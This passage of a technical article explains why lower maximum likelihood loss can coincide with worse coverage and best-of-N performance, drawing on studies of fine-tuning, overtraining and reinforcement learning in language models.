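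The assumption that the model family contains the data distribution is more doubtful. Suppose that for 99% of prompts the data answer is "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. Model C gives "yes" to these prompts only 30% of the time and is perfect on the rest, which puts its expected loss 0.086 nats above the minimum. Model D is perfect on the 99% but makes every good answer to the remaining 1% a thousand times too improbable, which puts its loss 0.069 nats above the minimum. If these are the only candidates, maximum likelihood selects D, even with unlimited data. But C never makes an answer more than 1.7 times too improbable, while D needs thousands of attempts to produce a good answer on one prompt in a hundred. Chen and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general and that they are less severe for convex families, but the distributions a neural network can represent usually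 do not form a convex family.

### Lower loss with worse coverage

Their other graph experiment shows that coverage can get worse while the divergence falls. Each graph had four valid paths. The training data used the path that followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the path that followed the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt determined which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. The divergence kept falling throughout fine-tuning, while coverage improved at first and then deteriorated.

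A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and considers only the two paths that the rules allow. If it gives each path a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 nats. If it instead matches the overall frequencies of 90% and 10%, its loss falls to 0.33 nats and its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 50% to 82%. But with eight attempts, the 50/50 model finds the right path 99.6% of the time and the 90/10 model only 95.7%, because the 90/10 model usually repeats the majority rule's path even when the other path is right.

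Chen and colleagues propose using a tournament to choose the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. For each pair of checkpoints, developers count how often the rival gives a held-out response at least N times the probability that the candidate does. They keep the candidate whose worst count against any rival is lowest. In the simplified example with N = 4, the matched model gives the minority path 10% and the even model gives it 50%, so the matched model loses on a tenth of the responses. The even model never loses by a factor of 4, so the tournament selects it, whereas the ordinary loss would select the matched model. In the real experiment, the tournament also picked better checkpoints for best-of-N than the divergence did. The method needs no new training and doesn't assume that any candidate is exactly right.

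The same conflict appears in larger models. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the ordinary loss on 12,000 math problems and their answers, without any working. They tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the data.

| Passes | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
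|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

They attribute the decline to overconfidence. The model gave its top answer an ever higher probability, but only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. More attempts help little when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Easy problems did the most damage, since further training on the easiest ones already made repeated sampling less successful late in the first pass.

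These results don't show that a better fit to the data distribution is harmful. Four passes over a small training set may have raised the loss on new problems even as the training loss fell, so the decline could be overfitting. In the graph experiment, by contrast, every fine-tuning batch was new and the divergence from the data fell. Some of the success with thousands of attempts may also be lucky guessing, because the model wrote only a final answer.

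*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better coverage before reinforcement learning leads to a better model afterwards. During supervised fine-tuning, the method skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since the start, leaving more of the training for the others. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained this way solved 1.7 percentage points fewer problems in one attempt than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, but 4.1 points more when given 16 attempts. On a set of 500 mathematical problems, the method made no difference. After the same reinforcement learning, models that started from TailSFT checkpoints solved up to 3.9 points more problems in one attempt. The gain is modest, and four of the five researchers also worked on *The Coverage Principle*, so independent replication would be valuable.

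### Overtraining

Coverage is a property of a model's output distribution, but later training changes its parameters. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving on every task they tested. After instruction tuning, however, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percentage points lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Its score was about the same as that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. They tuned the learning rate separately for each copy, so a single unsuitable learning rate doesn't explain the result.

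The copies came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate fell over time, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete learning rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first the improvement from more training outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the improvement. This happened earlier when the noise was larger. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

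The maximum likelihood objective does not measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its parameters. Two networks with the same output distribution have the same loss, even though they can respond differently to the same change in their weights.

It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model's turning point came at roughly 2,500, so the larger models might still decline with more training.

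### Loss as a guide across scale

The loss is still informative despite these results. Chen and colleagues cite several studies that fitted scaling laws to predict performance on later tasks from pretraining measures such as cross-entropy, and others in which cross-entropy predicted performance poorly or lower cross-entropy even went with worse performance. These findings are compatible. A large model usually has a much lower loss than a small model trained on far less data, and its coverage, knowledge and fluency tend to be better too. Two checkpoints from the end of one run have almost the same loss, so smaller effects, such as overconfidence or fragile parameters, can determine which is more useful.

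A developer can reasonably use the loss to decide how large a model to train, but should choose among the final checkpoints by testing them on the intended use. If that use is best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, the test should measure pass@N, with N set to about the number of attempts per problem that the later stage will make.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds or sharpens

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's rare successes more frequent, the coverage the model gained from maximum likelihood training limits what any later training can achieve. That coverage matters less if reinforcement learning can create new abilities.

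Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

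Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 96% of the problems on average, and the trained model only 51%.

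Base models might also reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model produced at least one correct derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME24, a much harder competition, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck is an unlikely explanation for most of the successes. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

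Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems that a model could solve. Distillation is usually also maximum likelihood training, on data that contain something the model lacked.

The main difficulty in this dispute is deciding what counts as "new". Most language models give every text a positive probability, so with enough attempts a base model would write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But if training raised a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, most users would call that a new ability, even though the base model could technically have written the solution before.

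Later studies have found exceptions. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but raised it slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%, for one with 4 billion. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model exceeded the limit on answer length in 21.6% of its attempts, compared with 1.2% afterward, so part of what it learned was to finish within the limit. Comparisons with a base model therefore depend on the answer length allowed.

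*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. So training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new solutions may come from the teacher, as in distillation. MaxRL is a stronger counterexample because it uses no teacher and still usually raised the chance of success over many attempts above the original model's. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from how ordinary reinforcement learning weights problems.

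Evidence from pretraining suggests that the starting point matters. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises experiments that varied the pretraining data mixture and then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns already established in pretraining, so models pretrained on different mixtures ended up behaving differently.

Even good coverage at the start may not last. Best-of-N always samples from the base model, but reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes with every update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the base model's coverage survives these updates. The drift towards the most common correct solution, described earlier, is one way training could destroy it.
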